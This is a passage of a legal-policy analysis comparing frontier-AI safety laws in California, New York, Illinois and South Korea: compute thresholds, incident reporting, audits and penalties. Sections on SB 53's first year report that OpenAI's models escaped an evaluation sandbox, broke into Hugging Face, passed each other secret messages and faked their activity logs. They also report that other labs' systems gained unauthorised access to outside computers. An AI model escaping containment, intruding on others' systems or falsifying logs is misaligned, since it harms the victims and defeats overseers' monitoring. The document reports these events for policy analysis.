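The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A specialised biology model is outside the law at any size because SB 53, unlike Biden's order, has no separate, lower threshold for such models.

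The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". This settles whether later training counts, which the Commerce Department left unclear in 2024 by referring to a single "training run". The hypothetical model from the first section, which passes 10^26 only if its reinforcement learning is counted, is therefore a frontier model in California.

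The statute also does not mention synthetic data or the compute used to train a teacher model in distillation. The European Commission's guidelines cover both, but SB 53 does not task any California agency with writing counting rules, so a developer has to decide for itself what to count and defend the choice if the Attorney General disagrees.

SB 53 also leaves unclear who is responsible when one company trains another's published model further. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 seems to make the result a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and neither company did so alone. On the most natural reading, the model has no frontier developer, so nobody owes any duties for it. The EU's rule on modifications has a similar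 gap, but California officials, unlike the EU's, cannot designate a model below the threshold. The EU also lets the developer of a model above the threshold argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, which SB 53 does not allow.

### When a developer becomes covered

Under the statute, a developer becomes covered when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, although the Assembly committee's analysis says in one place that someone who "plans to train" such a model is covered. If a company starts a smaller run and decides halfway through to add enough reinforcement learning to pass the threshold, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision. Biden's order applied earlier, from the planning stage.

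It is less clear whether the unfinished model is a frontier model, because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that an incident after 8 × 10^25 operations is not yet reportable. It probably is reportable, because the law also refers to a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which implies that a model can be one before training ends.

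Unlike Biden's order and the EU's AI Act, SB 53 does not require developers to tell the government when a model passes the threshold. Each developer determines for itself whether the law covers it, and the documents it must then publish do not have to include the operation count. If a company wrongly concluded that it was below 10^26, it would publish nothing, and officials would have to notice that the documents were missing.

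### Two tiers of duties

Every frontier developer has some duties. The rest apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly |
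| Transparency report on releasing a model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days; alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Risks from using models internally | No duty | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
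| Statements about catastrophic risk | No materially false or misleading statements | The same for statements about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory owned by a large company is in the upper tier. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue is in the lower tier, however powerful its model is.

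The framework is the law's central requirement. It must explain how the developer handles ten subjects, including securing unreleased model weights, using outside evaluators, and responding to incidents. It must also explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state therefore uses compute to pick the companies, and each company sets its own capability thresholds to decide which models need precautions. The state does not approve these thresholds, but a large developer must follow its published framework and can be fined for breaking it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

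SB 53 could reward vagueness, since a company that promises little has little to break. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning for the law's approach. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may be wrong by the time they apply, and the companies have much of the expertise. SB 53 therefore lets them design their own practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

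SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

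Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour alert is different, because it goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. Both duties cover only four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
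- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of a company's staff are not covered, though other California law protects them when they report violations. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

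Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, and only from a large frontier developer. A smaller frontier developer that hid a critical incident would break the law but owe nothing under this clause. For a large company, the penalty is modest compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover.

Several published summaries confuse the duties of large frontier developers with those of all frontier developers. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* says that the law applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but smaller frontier developers also have duties under it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that only the "largest developers" must report incidents, but all frontier developers must. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial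 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) makes the opposite mistake by saying that every frontier developer must set up an internal whistleblowing channel, when the law requires this only of large ones.

### Why changing the number takes a new law

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department can propose a different number or kind of test, including one based on capabilities, but it cannot adopt either. The 10^26 figure is in the statute, and the September 2025 amendments deleted the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage by regulation. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's threshold without new legislation.

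The statute requires the department to weigh three criteria. The test should be simple, outsiders should be able to verify the result, and developers should, if possible, be able to find out before training whether they will be covered. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Outsiders can check a capability test more easily, but nobody can run one before training. The department must also align with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. Federal law currently has no such definition.

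The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* is otherwise fairly favorable to the law, but argues that a fixed number will miss efficient new models while still catching older, inefficient ones. It also says the department may not persuade the legislature to act. Even if the legislature passed a bill in 2027, it would normally not take effect until January 2028.

### The first year

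Mondaq's guide for company lawyers, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime. In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53's effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

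SB 53 faced its first serious test in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment while being evaluated for hacking skills and had broken into Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but under SB 53's definition, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A cyberattack without human oversight can be a catastrophic risk, but only at a scale of around 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

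Deception is the closest fit. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so KQED goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes it. OpenAI would have had a better argument that the deception did not meet the remaining condition, which is that it show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute gives no way to measure this, and the developer makes the first judgement.

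Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because the companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate, but they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been.

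The Assembly committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Some of that uncertainty comes from the law's design. Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish, but incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have reported any incidents.

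Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for attacks by its agents. SB 53 would be an awkward basis for that because it penalizes missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and failures to follow a developer's own framework, not the damage a model does.

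Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is not neutral, and it is easy to claim that a bill that never took effect would have worked. The claim about audits is stronger, because SB 1047 would have required the company to undergo an outside audit every year. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna said that regulation should happen at the federal level.

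OpenAI's leaders had also opposed SB 1047, but on August 22 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that OpenAI wanted the bill to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to bypass other organisations' security controls, and to apply stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

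### Auditors and the September order

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from January 1, 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and nobody may take part in auditing a subject they were responsible for at the company in the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary, higher grade of auditor, the state-approved "independent verification organization".

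Both laws regulate auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one, so they don't restore the audits that lawmakers dropped from SB 53. A developer may still want an audit because it can help limit the company's legal liability for harm.

Nine days later Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved some of the deadlines in the two laws forward by about a year. It also told state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the recommendations are to cover independent evaluators working inside the laboratories, outside verification of the documents SB 53 requires, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a definition of critical incidents that includes the Hugging Face attack. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that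 the kill switch was in the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order directs officials and places no new duty on developers.

### The November recommendations

The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on November 18. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The Governor's office summarises the main proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving each company to write its own, and independent evaluators would check models throughout training, development and use. In an emergency, officials could order a company to shut a model down.

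Several of the recommendations would undo the cuts of September 2025. Audits would become mandatory, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would have 48 hours to report most critical incidents instead of 15 days. According to Wiblin's commentary *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which strongly supports the plan, developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. A covered developer would then have had to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

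The report also proposes that companies tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the danger unacceptable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors. Unlike the 10^26 threshold, which measures the computation that went into one model, this measure would track how a company is using its chips now. It would also require a definition of AI research that companies cannot avoid by relabelling the work, and Wiblin warns that drafters have yet to write one.

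None of the recommendations is law. The legislature returns on December 7, 2026, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he has promised to work with lawmakers on the recommendations once he takes office. Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap on AI-run research.

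Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the focus on independent evaluation. He had helped lead the working group behind SB 53. Wiener will not be in the state legislature to sponsor the next bill because voters have just elected him to Congress.

An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill would take effect on signing, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If Becerra called a special session, a bill could pass by simple majority and take effect about three months after the session ended.

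## New York and Illinois: the same line with different duties

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both use California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Neither law applies yet. New York's act and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. Both acts give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will also make large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

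### The bill New York passed in 2025

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), the RAISE Act's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared using AI without such a law to letting a child ride in a car with no seat belt.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing also cost more than $100 million. SB 1047 had the same two tests.

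The bill also dealt with distillation, which SB 53 does not mention. A smaller model trained on the outputs of a covered model would also have counted as a frontier model if the computing used to train it cost more than $5 million. At 2024 prices, $5 million bought roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the main threshold.

This clause would mainly have stopped large developers from treating their own distilled models as exempt, because the duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that spent $10 million distilling a rival's model would have had a frontier model but no duties.

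A covered developer would have had to write and publish a safety protocol and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. It could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, involving either a weapon of mass destruction or a crime the model committed without meaningful human intervention.

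### What the amendment changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the substance of the original with provisions taken largely from SB 53.

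| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any AI model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; some models distilled from one | Foundation models above 10^26 operations |
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | All frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
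| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not forbidden |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

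The largest loss from the amendments is the ban on releasing dangerous models. Hochul's concern about specificity was reasonable, since the bill did not define "unreasonable" risk. But the amended act also uses vague terms, including "materially increased catastrophic risk" from California's law.

The amendment also extended the act in some ways. It dropped the cost test, so cheaper computing will not take models outside the law. Developers with revenue below $500 million now have to publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical incidents, but, as in California, only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to do so.

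The deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours, but the list of reportable incidents became much shorter. The original list covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and unauthorised use. These incidents were reportable if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt.

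The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 would probably have triggered that duty. The amended act instead uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident, and a California official concluded that the attack fit none of them. If the same thing happened in February 2027, OpenAI could argue in New York that it had no incident to report and that the 72-hour deadline therefore did not apply.

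### New York's office and register

As of December 5, 2026, the RAISE Act imposes no duties on developers. The original version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, around March 19. About a week after that date, Hochul signed the amendment, which moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. Any claim based on that week would be very hard to sustain.

The amendment created an office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). On November 10 it opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1 (*Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, Infobae, 2026).

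To register, a company files a statement giving its addresses, contacts and main owners. A private company must name everyone who holds 5% or more, while a publicly traded company must name only those who hold 50% or more. Every registered company must renew its statement every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs.

DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Neither California nor, so far, the EU gives the public an official list like this, based on a compute threshold. The list will name companies, not models, and the act does not require a company to state how many operations it used. But if a well-known developer is missing, journalists and officials will be able to ask why.

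The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The state could also take enforcement action, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but a spokesperson would not explain how.

Unlike California's agencies, DIGIT can make rules to implement the act, and it can consider requiring more information from developers, such as follow-up reports after a critical incident. It cannot change the 10^26 figure, which is in the statute. It is less clear whether DIGIT could require reports on incidents outside the four statutory kinds. The act lets it add reporting requirements that help safety and transparency, but a developer could argue that the legislature chose the four kinds deliberately.

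A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review companies' safety frameworks. The Attorney General, who brings the cases for larger penalties, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department has set quarterly deadlines for large developers to send summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

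### Illinois's law and its dates

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The act has the same compute threshold as the other two states' laws and counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. It also uses the same $500 million revenue test and the same four kinds of critical safety incident.

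Illinois changed one phrase that may matter when one company further trains another's published model. California and New York define a frontier developer partly by how much computing power it "has used, or intends to use", so if the two companies pass the threshold only when their computing power is combined, neither seems to qualify. Illinois leaves out those words and covers anyone who trains a frontier model with computing power that meets the threshold. Since the total includes computing power used for later modifications, the Attorney General could argue that the second company is covered. That company could reply that only its own computing power counts, so the Illinois wording narrows the gap in coverage but does not clearly close it.

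The duties start on different dates:

| Duty in Illinois | Who owes it | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All, with more detail from large ones | January 1, 2027 |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | All | January 1, 2027 |
| Register with the state and pay a fee | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
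| Summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor each year | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |

The statute sets separate start dates only for registration, the framework and the audits. The other duties begin when the act takes effect.

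In 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments it made under its safety framework, but the state will not require a framework until 2028. In practice, California and New York will already require the same company to have one.

The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe a critical incident has happened. The developer must tell both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. As in California, an imminent risk of death or serious injury requires an alert within 24 hours. New York has the same two deadlines, and Infobae notes that the 24-hour alert there does not replace the 72-hour report.

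Illinois, like New York, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus a separate $1,000 a day for failing to register. Only large frontier developers face the first two penalties.

### The yearly audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could mislead because the act does not tell the auditor to test the model or decide whether it is safe.

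Even so, the audit could be demanding, because one of the duties is to follow the company's own framework. If a company promised in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, the auditor can look for proof that it did, though a company that promised very little could still pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

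The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require that this happen on its premises and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

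Illinois's rules on who may audit are looser. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but the state does not license or register auditors. California, by contrast, has a register for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one.

The Illinois audits may also be useful in California and New York. A developer will probably publish one framework for all three states, and each state can fine a large developer for not following it. If an Illinois auditor reports that a company skipped a promised test, the attorneys general of the other two states could read that finding on the company's website.

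### Developers based elsewhere

Neither state limits its law to companies with headquarters there. New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying a model includes making it available to someone else to use, so a San Francisco company that offers a frontier model to customers in Brooklyn has to comply. So does a Chinese company, although New York would find it harder to collect a penalty from it.

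The New York test applies to each model separately. Suppose a company trains a model in Texas and uses it only inside its Texas offices. New York's act would not cover that model, even if the company sold other models in New York. But if engineers in a New York office helped to build it, the company would have developed it partly in New York and the act would apply. Whether New York learns about a model that is still secret may therefore depend on where the company's staff work.

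Illinois uses almost the same words, but only in its registration rule. Its other duties apply to any "frontier developer" and don't explicitly require a connection to Illinois. A court would probably require one, and selling access to people in the state should be enough.

### Complying once for several governments

Neither law lets a company satisfy its duties by complying with another state's law. A developer that reports an incident to California still has to report it separately in New York and Illinois. But it can reuse much of the paperwork. The frameworks must cover the same ten subjects. Developers can also put all the facts required in a transparency report in the longer document, often called a system card, that they already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

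Both states make some allowance for federal rules, but New York's covers only incident reporting. DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are roughly as strict as the state's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version, but must send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government.

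Illinois would let developers comply with a federal standard instead of the whole act, but its conditions are harder to meet. The federal standard must also require independent audits substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's own. No federal statute or regulation now requires such audits of frontier developers, so they cannot yet use this option.

Under the Illinois clause, a developer that declares it will follow a designated federal standard breaks state law if it then falls short. Because guidance documents can qualify as standards, the clause could make federal guidance enforceable in Illinois even if it is not enforceable under federal law.

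Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. It would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. SB 315 contains neither the liability shield nor the European option.

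### Whether three states make a national standard

Supporters of these laws present them as a substitute for the federal law that Congress has not passed. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, Hochul said New York's act created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation. Capitol News Illinois described his signature as part of a state-led push for a national framework.

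Part of the industry also supports aligning the RAISE Act with California's law. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York technology companies, said this would reduce "patchwork policy". But the law firm Wiley called the amended act "another unique state standard" in an alert republished on Mondaq as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

They describe different parts of the laws. The states agree almost completely on who is covered and what counts as a catastrophe, but they agree less on what a company must do.

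| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue thresholds | 10^26 operations; $500 million | Same | Same |
| Kinds of critical safety incident | Four | Same four | Same four |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
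| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company can handle most of these differences by following the strictest rule. The incident definitions match, so a developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason to wait the 15 days California allows. An audit for Illinois will examine a framework that the company uses everywhere. In this limited sense the three laws set a national standard, because every large American developer wants customers in at least one of these states and is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each.

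The three laws mostly require disclosure. None sets a minimum level of safety or forbids the release of a dangerous model. New York's original bill would have forbidden such a release, but legislators dropped that provision, partly to match California's SB 53. Aligning the state laws made the rules simpler for companies, but it also spread SB 53's weaknesses, including its narrow definition of an incident.

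No single body keeps the three states' rules aligned. Their attorneys general can interpret the same phrase differently, and each legislature can amend its own law. California's November 2026 recommendations would require developers to report any loss of control, usually within 48 hours. If only California adopted them, a company might have to tell California about an incident that it could legally withhold from New York and Illinois. Congress could also override all three laws.

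The states do not yet have a common way to share what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes exchanging confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's act seems to allow this, since it lets DIGIT pass reports to other governmental entities. Illinois's list of permitted recipients is narrower. It covers the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not clearly include officials in other states. New York might therefore be able to share its reports with Illinois without getting any back.

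### Bills in other states

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an "emerging consensus" on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Besides the three enacted laws, it lists Michigan's HB 4668 and a Massachusetts Senate bill. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan bill in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so support for such rules extends beyond Democratic states.

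Neither the Michigan bill nor the Massachusetts bill had become law by July 2026. Both states' legislative terms end around the new year, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois, which enacted its law that July, as the third state to adopt a comprehensive frontier safety law. The count also leaves out Arizona's HB 4098, which has a threshold of 10^26.

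## South Korea's AI Basic Act and the position in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act has imposed safety duties on some AI systems since January 22, 2026. The duties apply only to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, essentially the same threshold as in the three American state laws. In South Korea, however, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious harm. Just before the Act took effect, the government said that no system anywhere met all the conditions. For at least the first year, the government will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases.

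The UK and Japan have no binding compute threshold for training, and China's main rules on generative AI do not use one.

### The figure and the two further conditions

Article 32 of the Act creates the safety duty but leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, a regulation that the president issues without a vote in the National Assembly. The draft decree set it at "not less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations" of cumulative computation used for training, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, gave the same figure on January 21, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026).

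*South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the Stimson Center, gives the threshold in operations per second, a mistake some news outlets also made about Biden's order.

The most detailed account of how the duty works comes from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It commented on a draft ministry notice in BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026). Article 32 applies to a system only if it meets all three of these conditions:

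- its cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 operations
- its operator builds and runs it with state-of-the-art AI technology
- it risks a broad and serious impact on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights

California's threshold applies whether or not a model is dangerous, and in the EU it is up to the provider to disprove the risk. A South Korean operator can instead argue that its system does not meet the second or third condition. Under Article 32, the ministry also cannot cover a dangerous system below 10^26, whereas the European Commission can designate one.

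A smaller system may still be subject to duties as "high-impact" AI, a separate category based on use in areas such as energy, medicine and hiring. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), these duties include explaining the system's results and providing for human intervention. A system could fall into both categories and be subject to both sets of duties.

### How the ministry chose the number

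The ministry said it had considered advances in AI and foreign rules, such as the American threshold of 10^26. It published its first draft on September 8, 2025, almost eight months after Trump revoked the federal reporting threshold and before Newsom signed SB 53. South Korea therefore took its number from the United States when no safety or reporting duty there used it.

The draft drew objections from industry. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, criticized compute thresholds as blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and called for oversight based on how systems perform. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked for more precise definitions. In December, BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령 (안)에 관한 의견서* (2025) asked the ministry to suspend Articles 31 to 36, which contain the Act's main duties for companies.

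The ministry refused to suspend the duties and kept the decree largely as drafted, but it promised to enforce the duties flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Civil groups, including the human rights lawyers' association Minbyun, complained that the Act did too little to protect people from harm by AI.

Unlike California, South Korea can change the threshold without a new law, by amending the decree. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* records one amendment, on July 20, 2026, but the threshold was still 10^26 when BSA wrote in August.

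### Whether any system is covered

Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, told reporters on January 20 that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. In ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026), Kim describes the duty as preparation for much more powerful systems rather than a way to regulate today's technology. The ministry does not appear to have named a covered system since then.

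Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung made a stronger claim in a social media post after the Act took effect, writing that the clause was for superintelligent AI trained with around 10^26 operations and that no such AI existed yet. ZDNet Korea quoted the post in *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026).

Ryu's description makes the threshold sound much higher than it is. The threshold is only about 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and outside estimates put some models released in 2025 above it. Kim's statement is easier to defend because it refers to all the criteria. A model could have passed 10^26 and still be exempt if the ministry did not consider its risks broad and serious enough. But if the ministry reads the third condition that strictly, the compute figure has little effect, since coverage will depend on how officials judge each system's risks.

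### What an operator must do

An operator of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. South Korean officials may therefore learn things about a covered system that the public doesn't, whereas California relies more on documents that developers publish.

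These duties come from the Act and the decree, but much of the detail is in texts that did not bind anyone when BSA wrote:

| Text | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Creates the safety duty | In force since January 22, 2026 |
| Enforcement decree | Sets the figure of 10^26 | In force since January 22, 2026 |
| Safety assurance guidelines | Explain how to comply | Published January 22, 2026; not binding |
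| Notice on carrying out the safety duty | Would set counting rules, responsible companies and incident deadlines | Still a draft on August 24, 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes the guidelines as a reference for companies. They cover how to decide whether a system qualifies, who is responsible for it and how to submit results. The notice, unlike the guidelines, would be binding. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the ministry had already included a version of the notice in its 2025 package of draft rules. The ministry does not appear to have finalised the notice by December 2026.

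### Counting compute under the draft notice

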